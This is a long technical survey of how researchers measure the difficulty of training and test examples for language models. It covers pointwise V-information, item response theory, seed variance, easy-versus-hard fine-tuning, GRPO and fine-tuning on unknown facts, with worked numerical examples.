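The researchers suspected that many hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled. They tested this by flipping 1% of the training labels and fine-tuning again, which lowered the model's confidence on those examples. They then used low confidence to flag suspicious labels in the original data and rechecked a sample by hand. In one dataset, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In another, the figures were 76% and 4%.

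Low confidence is therefore a good way to find labels worth checking, but a quarter to a third of the flagged examples were correctly labelled. The two measures can't separate a rare but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one, because the model may give the label a low probability throughout training in both cases.

### Pointwise V-information

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures how much an input helps a given family of models to predict the label. V stands for that family, such as all versions of BERT. Encrypting a review makes its information unusable for BERT, even though none of the information is removed.

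The method fine-tunes two copies of the model. One copy, g′, trains on the inputs and labels as usual. The other, g, trains on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an input x with label y is then

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Suppose there are three equally common labels, so g gives each a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.58 − 0.15 = 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it 0.1, the PVI is 1.58 − 3.32 = −1.74 bits, so the model would have done better by ignoring the input.

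BERT started to make mistakes at a PVI of about 0.5 bits on SNLI, MNLI and CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. PVI was also fairly stable on SNLI, with correlations above 0.85 between fine-tuning seeds and above 0.80 between models. On CoLA, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65.

BERT got all ten of the CoLA test sentences with the lowest PVI wrong, and the researchers judged some of these to be mislabelled. For example, "Cynthia chewed" was labelled "ungrammatical", although "chew" doesn't need an object. But others, such as "Sue gave to Bill a book", were labelled correctly, so a low PVI can't identify a mislabelled example by itself either.

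Its main advantage is that one can remove part of the input and measure what is lost. For SNLI pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, the average PVI was:

| Input | Average PVI |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 bits |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 bits |
| Second sentence only | 0.57 bits |
| First sentence only | 0.03 bits |

Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another by reading only the second, so the 0.57 bits must come from habits of the people who wrote the sentences. Word order, which should matter a lot, contributed almost nothing. Entailment pairs with no words in common had the lowest average PVI, which suggests that the model makes errors on such pairs because it relies on shared words as a clue.

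PVI also depends on the fine-tuning data. "That was great!" can have one PVI among restaurant reviews and another among film reviews. The score therefore combines difficulty with unfamiliarity, as the confusion score does. (A later version, in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023), works through examples in a prompt.)

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each question i has a difficulty β_i and each test-taker j has an ability θ_j:

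P(j answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

This is close to the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet, with a slightly different curve. Here are the probabilities for two questions and two language models:

| | Easy question (β = −1) | Hard question (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (θ = 0) | 73% | 12% |
| Strong model (θ = 2) | 95% | 50% |

In practice, researchers only have the right and wrong answers, and look for the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

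Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used models' answers to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets on subjects such as mathematics and school science. Testing thousands of models would have been too expensive, so they downloaded existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and later used these groups for fine-tuning.

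If every model answers every question, the formula adds little, because it ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong. It is more useful when different models answer different questions, because it then corrects for how good those models were.

One number per question also can't separate kinds of difficulty. If the answer key is wrong, good models' correct answers will be marked wrong and the question will look very hard. But the formula can show when difficulty is a poor explanation for a failure. The strong model in the table should fail the easy question only 5% of the time, so a failure there probably has another cause, such as bad luck or damage from fine-tuning.

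### How far people and models agree

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with measures based on people's judgement or on the length of the problem. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative:

| Measure | Dataset | Correlation with difficulty for models |
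|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

On ARC, a set of school science questions, school grade and experts' ratings had only weak positive correlations with difficulty for models. These results are better evidence of how difficulty for people relates to difficulty for models than the results for length, because a long answer isn't necessarily hard for people.

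Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear predictors of a problem's difficulty on the internal activations of 60 language models as the models read the problem. The best correlation between predicted difficulty and the difficulty scores was 0.88 for competition mathematics, where the scores were based on people's results, and 0.58 for GSM8K, where they were based on language models' results.

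These results are compatible with Kordi's, because the activations can contain information about how hard people find a problem even if the model's own errors follow a different pattern. The difference between 0.88 and 0.58 is harder to interpret, because the two sets of problems differ in more than the source of their scores. School arithmetic problems may vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would make them harder to rank.

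People and models seem to agree more about which examples are unclear. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more about examples with a low PVI, and *Dataset Cartography* also found a link between its scores and annotator agreement. So a model's difficulty score may predict whether annotators would dispute a label better than it predicts how many years of school someone needs to answer the question.

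### The circularity objection

If our only evidence that a sarcastic review is hard is that models get it wrong, then saying the review classifier misread it because it is hard only restates the failure.

PVI is an example of the problem. With three equally common labels, the threshold of 0.5 bits corresponds to a 47% probability for the right label. Below that, another label can easily have a higher probability, which makes the model's answer wrong. Saying that the model fails on examples with a low PVI is therefore close to saying that it fails when it gives the right label a low probability.

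Prediction depth is less vulnerable to this circularity, because the depth of a held-out image doesn't depend on its true label. The network could have been wrong as often about images with a low depth as about those with a high depth, so it was a real discovery that it was wrong less often. Researchers who use the other measures have to avoid the circularity in some other way.

**Scores from other models.** Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, which had not been used to score the questions' difficulty, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. Difficulty is therefore at least partly shared between models, so a failure on a question scored as difficult probably isn't a quirk of one model or training run. But the scores don't explain why the models fail. They might all have seen too few similar examples, or the answer key might be wrong.

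If researchers score examples for difficulty before fine-tuning, they can test whether the scores predict the fine-tuned model's failures. The scores also help show what fine-tuning changed. If models could answer a question before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model can't, fine-tuning is a more likely cause than the question itself. If they couldn't, the failure predates fine-tuning but still needs an explanation.

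Properties of the input, such as the number of words two sentences share, don't depend on any model's answers and can explain what makes an example hard. But they often predict failure poorly, as most of Kordi's correlations show.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, tested a measure that needs the model but no labels. It is the average distance between the model's internal representations of different questions. When they assembled groups of 100 questions with known shares of right answers, the distance rose steadily with that share. The measure applies to groups of questions, so it can't explain a particular error.

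The most convincing reply is to change the supposed source of difficulty and see whether the errors change too. In a simple case, *Dataset Cartography* flipped the labels of some examples, so the researchers knew why those examples had become hard to learn. For the entailment pairs, one could add many pairs without shared words to the fine-tuning data. If the errors then disappeared, the lack of such pairs would be a cause in the sense used so far, and calling the misclassified pairs "hard" would be shorthand for that lack.

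An intervention can show why a model failed only if it changes one thing at a time. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of a small mathematics model in the "easier" direction, and its accuracy improved at every level of difficulty. But the shift also stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly and led it to write more code. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had failed because its activations represented the problems as hard.

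### How much of a single failure is chance

A difficulty score for one example means little if the model would have answered differently after another fine-tuning run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the classic demonstration of such variation in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the initial values of the last layer. BERT is now of historical interest, but hardly anyone has repeated a fine-tuning experiment as many times since.

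All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 test examples from the same distribution. They all got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong. A typical run made about 1,550 errors, so only about a third of its errors were common to all runs.

The 526 shared errors are the ones most likely to be explained by the examples themselves. Some of these examples had labels that were arguably wrong. Others required counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. In a few cases the researchers couldn't see any difficulty. For example, every run failed to label "Obviously, the answer is yes" as following from "Clearly, yes".

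Requiring 100 failures out of 100 is a strict standard. Zhong and colleagues used their 50 models of each size to estimate something more useful, the chance that an error would recur. Let a be the share of models that get an example right. Its expected error then splits into

1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the probability that two independent models, A and B, are both wrong. The second is the probability that A is wrong and B is right. Zhong and colleagues divided the second term further, into variation from fine-tuning and variation from pretraining. Averaged over the MNLI test examples, the results for their smallest and largest models were:

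| | Smallest BERT | Largest BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 20.3% | 11.1% |
| Changes with the fine-tuning seed | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Changes with the pretraining seed | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Total error | 25.6% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning the largest model again with a new seed would therefore correct about 27% of its errors (4.3 out of 16.1). It would also introduce about as many new ones, so accuracy would hardly change. The smallest model made more errors, but a new seed would correct only 14% of them.

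Difficulty may still play a part in these 27% of the errors. A model that gets an example right in half of its runs is near the boundary between two answers, and the seed determines which one it gives. On an easy example, the seed makes no difference. Repeated runs can therefore also measure difficulty in a way that a single run can't. Even three runs are not many, because a model that gets an example right half the time has a one in eight chance of getting it wrong in all three.

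The effect of chance on single examples mostly cancels out in an average, but not always. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The estimated standard deviations on an infinitely large test set are 0.21 and 2.08 points. The BERT-base runs were about equally good and differed mainly in which test examples they got right, while some BERT-large runs were really worse than others.

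### Chance and unfamiliar inputs

Chance affects accuracy far more on some unfamiliar inputs. McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One type of example swaps subject and object, as "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to 66%, although the models scored almost the same on MNLI. A model can do well on the training data whichever answer it gives to the swapped sentences, so small random differences can determine which rule it learns.

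According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that runs that used grammar and runs that used the shortcut lie in separate "basins", or regions of low training error. This differs from an example being close to the boundary, because a whole category of examples succeeds or fails together, depending on which basin fine-tuning happened to reach.

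A researcher with only one of these models might have concluded either that the shift from MNLI to HANS makes BERT fail completely or that BERT still performs fairly well. The shift was the same in every run, so it can't by itself explain why the results differed.

### Repeated runs of newer models

Larger models still have this problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, three times with different seeds:

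| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They had spent weeks building new datasets to fix what they thought was a problem with the old one. They calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per version, and a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

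Many of the extra errors weren't due to hard questions. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of statement didn't change. Someone who analysed only that run could easily have concluded that true statements are difficult.

Other experiments from 2026 vary in how much the seed matters:

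- In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), more training data seemed to improve a 7-billion-parameter model with the original seed, but the improvement vanished when the researchers averaged over three new ones. Only 6.2% of the test items changed with the seed, and the runs largely agreed on which items were hard.
- *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten runs of RoBERTa with an average accuracy of 69.7% and a standard deviation of 13.9 points. One run failed to identify a single positive example.
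- *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes three runs of Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One lost no accuracy, one lost 11% and one collapsed.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can also miss variation that comes from pretraining. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well fine-tuned models generalised. Zhong and colleagues had found that fine-tuning seeds mattered two to eight times as much as pretraining seeds, but they measured changes in the answers to single examples. Most of those changes cancel out in an overall score, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

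When a language model picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, chance can also change its score from one run to the next without any retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 points. Scores varied most on the smaller test sets, because a single question was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

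This kind of chance affects difficulty scores too. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines difficulty labels based on repeated attempts at each problem. With 32 attempts, the sets of problems selected using two separately trained models had an overlap of 0.751 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either). Testing one model twice gave an overlap of only 0.798, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between training runs also occurred without any difference in training. With 128 attempts, the overlap between two tests of the same model rose to 0.877.

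## Fine-tuning on easy and on hard examples

Difficulty scores can predict which questions a fine-tuned model will get wrong. To find out why, researchers can change the difficulty of the fine-tuning data while keeping the task the same. If a model fails hard questions because it trained only on easy ones, training on hard ones should help.

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on each of the ten difficulty groups, or bins, that they had made from IRT scores. Bin 0 holds the questions that are easiest for language models and bin 9 the hardest. They used seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets, which gave 420 fine-tuned models, and tested each one on the other nine bins of the same dataset.

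Fine-tuning helped most on the bins next to the training bin. The benefit shrank as the distance grew, and at large distances the fine-tuned model was sometimes worse than the original. This happened in both directions, from easy to hard and from hard to easy, but its extent varied between datasets:

| Dataset | Questions per bin | Effect of fine-tuning on one bin |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 1,203 | Models trained on bin 0 did well on nearby bins but much worse from bin 5 upwards |
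| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 525 | Models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 132 | Moderate gains on other bins for Qwen2.5 models, none on most bins for Llama models |
| ARC (school science) | 117 | Almost no change on any bin |

Many of these training sets are very small, so some of the weak transfer may be due to a lack of data. On two other datasets with fewer than 55 questions per bin, the models learned nothing measurable.

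When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, every model got significantly worse, so they replaced these solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. Models are least likely to solve the hardest problems, so the hardest bins may have kept more of the original solutions. If so, some of the harm from training on hard MATH problems could be due to the style of the solutions.

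### Easy data that worked almost as well

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, came to a more optimistic conclusion. They tested models only on hard questions and compared three accuracies: without any training examples, with easy ones and with hard ones. Their measure is

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

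If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy data recovers 8/10 of the gap, or 80%. The results for Llama-2-70b were between 70% and 100%:

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% (± 10) |
| MMLU, science subjects | High school | College | 97% (± 59) |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% (± 60) |
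| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 72% (± 93) |

Only the ARC estimate is precise. These figures also come from placing eight or ten examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't fine-tuning in the usual sense. Hase and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 160 examples with QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA. Fine-tuning on easy data again recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but did worse on GSM8K.

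Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples often improved accuracy only slightly, from 48.3% to 52.8% on all MMLU questions and from 85.9% to 89.5% on all ARC questions. This left little room for hard examples to do better than easy ones. There was much more room on GSM8K, the dataset where easy data fell short, because accuracy there rose from 4.8% to 52.6%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples are enough to bring out knowledge the pretrained model already has. This works less well if the examples are much easier than the test questions. On college-level test questions, replacing eighth-grade examples with third-grade ones reduced the share of the gap recovered from 74% to 57%.

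Easy data can even be the better choice if hard questions are more difficult to label. In one experiment, Hase and colleagues mislabelled hard training data at twice the rate of easy data. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy data gave better results on hard MMLU questions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study defined difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used measures based on people, such as school grade, which are a poor guide to which questions are hard for language models. For example, one third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. That question is in the hardest bin for models, while an eighth-grade question about the harm done by dams is in the easiest.

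Kordi and colleagues found that the questions at each human level were spread roughly evenly over their ten bins. A set of 160 third-grade questions and a set of 160 eighth-grade questions would then each contain about 16 from each bin. The two sets would be about equally hard for a language model, so we expect models trained on them to do about equally well.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on smaller models' confidence in the right answer. Their model also did worse on questions that people find harder, so the human measures weren't meaningless.

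Splitting examples into only a few difficulty levels may hide some of the decline. If we divided Kordi's bins into two halves, bin 4 would count as easy and bin 5 as hard, even though training on one tends to help with the other. The average over each half would include many such close pairs. Hase and colleagues also saw a decline when they widened the gap by moving from eighth grade to third grade, so the two studies agree about the effect of distance in difficulty.

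The baselines also differed, since Kordi and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning on one bin improved on the original model, while Hase and colleagues asked whether training on easy examples worked as well as training on hard ones. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues found almost no improvement whichever bin they trained on. By their standard this is a failure to generalise, but one could equally say that easy data worked as well as hard data.

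Fine-tuning on a mixture of easy and hard examples avoids much of the problem. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the performance of Llemma-7b, a language model for mathematics, got worse when it was fine-tuned on easy questions and tested on hard ones, and also when it was fine-tuned on hard questions and tested on easy ones. The model fine-tuned on all the data did best on the full set of test questions.

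### Harder examples need more data

The best level of difficulty also depends on how many examples there are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, first divided three datasets into thirds by the length of the worked solutions, and fine-tuned a small mathematics model on each third. The medium third gave the best result on one dataset and the easy third on the other two:

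| Training data | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

A later experiment varied difficulty and quantity together, with seven levels of difficulty and between 1,000 and 128,000 examples. For each quantity, accuracy rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell. With more data or a stronger pretrained model, the peak moved towards harder examples.

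One experiment investigated the failure by fine-tuning a model on generated arithmetic problems that all had the same number of operations. After training on fairly easy problems, the model improved on easy test problems and got worse on harder ones. After training on very hard problems with too little data, it got worse at every difficulty level, even though it had fitted its training data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues explain this with two gaps. The generalisation gap is the extra error on new problems of the same difficulty as the training ones. The extrapolation gap is the further error that results from testing at other levels. They derive an upper limit on the test error which, leaving out some smaller terms, is

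test error ≤ training error + C√(K / 2n) + C · TV

Here n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible error on one example. K measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state, and TV (total variation distance) measures how much the training and test distributions differ. "Error" here is based on the probabilities the model gives to the correct solution, not on the share of wrong answers.

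More data shrinks the generalisation gap but not the extrapolation gap. Here is an invented example, in which four times as much data halves the generalisation gap:

| | Generalisation gap | Extrapolation gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy data, 1,000 examples | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Hard data, 1,000 examples | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Easy data, 4,000 examples | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Hard data, 4,000 examples | 6 | 4 | 10 |

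Easy data is better with 1,000 examples and hard data is better with 4,000. The formula doesn't prove that real datasets behave this way, because it doesn't require K to be larger for hard data. Liu, Chen and colleagues assume that K is larger because harder problems probably force the model to change more.

If they are right, Kordi's hard bins were at a disadvantage, because most contained a few hundred questions or fewer, and hard data should do worst at that size.

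### Reinforcement learning on hard problems

The studies discussed so far mostly trained models to copy given answers. With reinforcement learning, hard examples have sometimes worked much better. According to Kordi and colleagues, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) found that training on the hardest examples consistently beat training on the full set, while easy examples brought minimal gains.

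Their training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts each problem several times, and training then favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a probability p of solving the problem each time, the chance of getting a useful mixture is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

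| Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a useful mixture |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |

Training on problems that the model nearly always solves is therefore useless, which fits the result of Pikus and colleagues, but so is training on problems that it almost never solves.

This may be why another experiment with GRPO had the opposite result. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) compared training on all five levels of MATH with training on levels 1 to 3 only. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on the easier levels, but only 12.5% after training on all five. Training on the easier levels also worked better than training on a random sample of the same size from all five levels, so the smaller quantity of data doesn't explain the result. A model this small probably solved too few of the hardest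 problems to learn from them.

The training method can also determine whether easy examples help with hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of planning and similar tasks. Every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved results on the more complex instances, and GRPO worked best. A model that fails on hard problems after supervised fine-tuning on easy ones might therefore have succeeded if it had been trained on the same data with another method.

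Training only on very easy or very hard examples can be a poor choice even when the model gets detailed feedback on its own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and a stronger model supplies the training signal. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that this method worked with either very easy or very hard mathematics problems, but generally worked better with a varied mixture.

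### Four tiers of competition problems

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked at which problems become solvable as fine-tuning data increases. They used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and sorted them into four tiers by how well six models did on them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's long, self-checking solutions:

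| Tier | Problems | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 examples | 20,000 examples | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 71.9% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 13.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| Hard | 12 | 1.0% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 78.1% |
| Extremely hard | 4 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.4% |

The large jump on medium problems is partly a result of how Sun and colleagues defined the tier. They classed a problem as medium if models with a small amount of fine-tuning solved it more than half the time.

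About 1,000 long solutions in R1's style were enough to produce the jump, and the topic (algebra, geometry or logic puzzles) hardly mattered. Short solutions, or solutions in the style of another model (Gemini), worked less well. To solve these problems, the original model therefore mainly needed a different way of working, which it could learn from almost any kind of problem, rather than more knowledge of mathematics.

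Too few examples did harm. After fine-tuning on 100 solutions, accuracy on the easy tier fell from 71.9% to 40.6%. (The tier has only four problems, with eight attempts at each.)

On hard problems, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. A public model trained from the same starting point on about a million examples reached 64.6%. Sun and colleagues describe this as a plateau at about 65%, but the figure comes from the largest dataset, so it isn't clear that accuracy had stopped rising. Models that were trained with reinforcement learning or could run code reached 71% to 78%.

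Topic similarity had a small effect. Fine-tuning on the problems most similar to the medium and hard test problems gave an overall accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 55.7% for a random mixture and 49.6% for deliberately dissimilar problems. Compared with the random mixture, unfamiliar topics explain only about 6 of the 50.4 percentage points of error after fine-tuning on the dissimilar problems.

Extremely hard problems seem to require unusual approaches. One is to find the probability that a regular octagon with corners randomly coloured red or blue can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The simplest method is to work through each possible number of blue corners, but R1 kept trying a more complicated formula based on the rotation angles. Models trained on R1's solutions tend to copy its strategies, so training on more of those solutions may not help with problems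 like this.

### How errors build up over several steps

Sun and colleagues also broke a hard geometry problem into four steps and tested models on each step separately. If a solution needs every step and the steps succeed independently, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances for each step. For LIMO, a model fine-tuned on about 800 examples, this is

1.00 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.25 = 0.19

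The products are fairly close to the models' actual success rates, considering that each figure comes from only eight attempts:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 25% | 19% | 12.5% |
| s1.1 (about 1,000 examples) | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 33% | 37.5% |
| QwQ (large-scale training) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75% |

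In this problem, the last step lowers the product the most. If LIMO always got that step right, the product would be 77%. If it always got the first three steps right instead, the product would be only 25%.

A problem can be hard because its solution is long, even if no step is unfamiliar or especially difficult. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps correctly only 54% of the time. Raising its reliability to 99% per step increases this to 82%.

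The formula is only approximate, because a model can correct a mistake or solve the problem a different way. On a second problem, LIMO failed one step in all eight attempts, so the product is zero, but it still solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts.

Unreliable steps also explain why a model can solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others. After fine-tuning on 1,000 geometry problems, the Qwen model solved 90% of the AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same 90% in only eight attempts. On average, the fine-tuned model was right 58.6% of the time and R1 78.8%.

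### Difficulty for newer models

The four tiers reflect how hard problems were for models from 2025, so a problem in the top tier may be easy for a current model. Results on programming problems show how much difficulty can change with newer models. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode, which labels a third of them "Hard". Each model had one attempt at each problem in each of seven programming languages.

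The smaller gpt-5.4-mini solved 99% of the easy problems and 73% of the hard ones. For gpt-6-astra the labels made almost no difference. It solved 99.7% overall, which means that it failed about two of its 693 attempts. Even if both failures were on hard problems, it solved 99% of those. (The problems are public and almost certainly in the models' training data, so memorisation may have helped.)

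An explanation such as "the problem was hard" can therefore go out of date as models improve.

### Whether a difficulty gap is a distribution shift

When a model is trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the distribution of inputs changes while the right answer to each question stays the same. This is an input shift by the usual definition, but researchers differ on whether to call it a distribution shift. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) treats problems harder than the training ones as out-of-distribution, and Liu, Chen and colleagues call the mismatch a distribution shift. Kordi and colleagues say that training and testing on the same dataset avoids distribution shift, even though they train and test on different difficulty bins.

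Like the newer CIFAR-10 pictures, a question can be both hard and unlike the training data. Researchers can separate the two effects with a similar comparison, training one model on easy questions and another on hard ones, then testing both on new hard questions. Only the extra errors made by the model trained on easy questions can be due to the difference in difficulty between its training and test questions.

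Hase's measure can be used to calculate how much of a model's error comes from the shift between easy training questions and hard test questions. In the example where easy data recovers 80% of the gap, the model trained on easy questions is wrong 42% of the time and the one trained on hard questions 40%, so the shift accounts for 2 of the 42 points. The same calculation isn't possible for Kordi's experiment, because it has no held-out test questions from the training bin.

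Comparing a fine-tuned model's accuracy on easy and hard questions doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed its accuracy on either. The models in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* were already less accurate on harder problems before fine-tuning. Suppose a model scores 70% on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, and fine-tuning on easy problems raises these to 90% and 50%. The gap has grown from 30 points to 40, even though the model has improved on both.

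A translation experiment shows that the shift can also be large. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared training sets of equal size and measured how often a fine-tuned model translated specialist terms correctly. Accuracy was 78.7% with only easy examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. Replacing the easy examples with hard ones therefore removed 11.2 of the 21.3 points of error. Making only a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of this improvement.

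But hard examples may also teach a model more, whether or not they resemble the test. The largest gain, 15.7 points, was for translation into Russian, although the terminology data contained no Russian. A better match between training and test difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the only reason hard examples helped.

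## Fine-tuning on facts the pretrained model does not know

Fine-tuning on a thousand long solutions was enough for a model to solve most medium-difficulty competition problems, apparently because it had already learned the mathematics it needed. But if a model never learned an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthplace, it can only guess when asked about it.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when fine-tuning data contain facts the pretrained model never learned (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model, and EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions made from the public database Wikidata. The questions follow templates such as "Where was [E] born?" and "What is the capital of [E]?", and the model must answer from memory.

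### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers tested the pretrained model on every question. They gave it each question in ten different prompts, and each prompt began with four solved examples of the same type. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

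| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

They call the method SliCK (sampling-based categorisation of knowledge).

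A model may still have some trace of a fact classed as "Unknown". If it has a 1% chance of giving the right answer each time, all 160 sampled answers will still be wrong in 20% of cases. With a 3% chance, this would happen less than 1% of the time. An answer also has to match the expected one exactly to be marked correct. In a check of 100 answers marked wrong, 10 were paraphrases of the expected answer or differed from it only in how specific they were.

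The unknown category still predicted failure very well. The model never got more than 3.2% of the test questions in that category right, whatever data it was fine-tuned on.

### Errors without distribution shift

In one experiment, the 6,142 fine-tuning examples contained the four categories in their natural proportions. The test questions came from the same dataset and used the same 12 templates but were about other people, places and works, so there was hardly any distribution shift. With early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate development set peaks, the model still answered only 43.5% of the test questions correctly.

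Gekhman and colleagues give the accuracy for each category and the number of test questions in it, so we can estimate where the errors came from:

| Category | Test questions | Accuracy | Errors (estimate) | Share of all errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 2,464 | 98.0% | 49 | 1% |
| Maybe known | 2,699 | 67.6% | 874 | 15% |
| Weakly known | 1,856 | 14.1% | 1,594 | 27% |
| Unknown | 3,462 | 1.8% | 3,400 | 57% |

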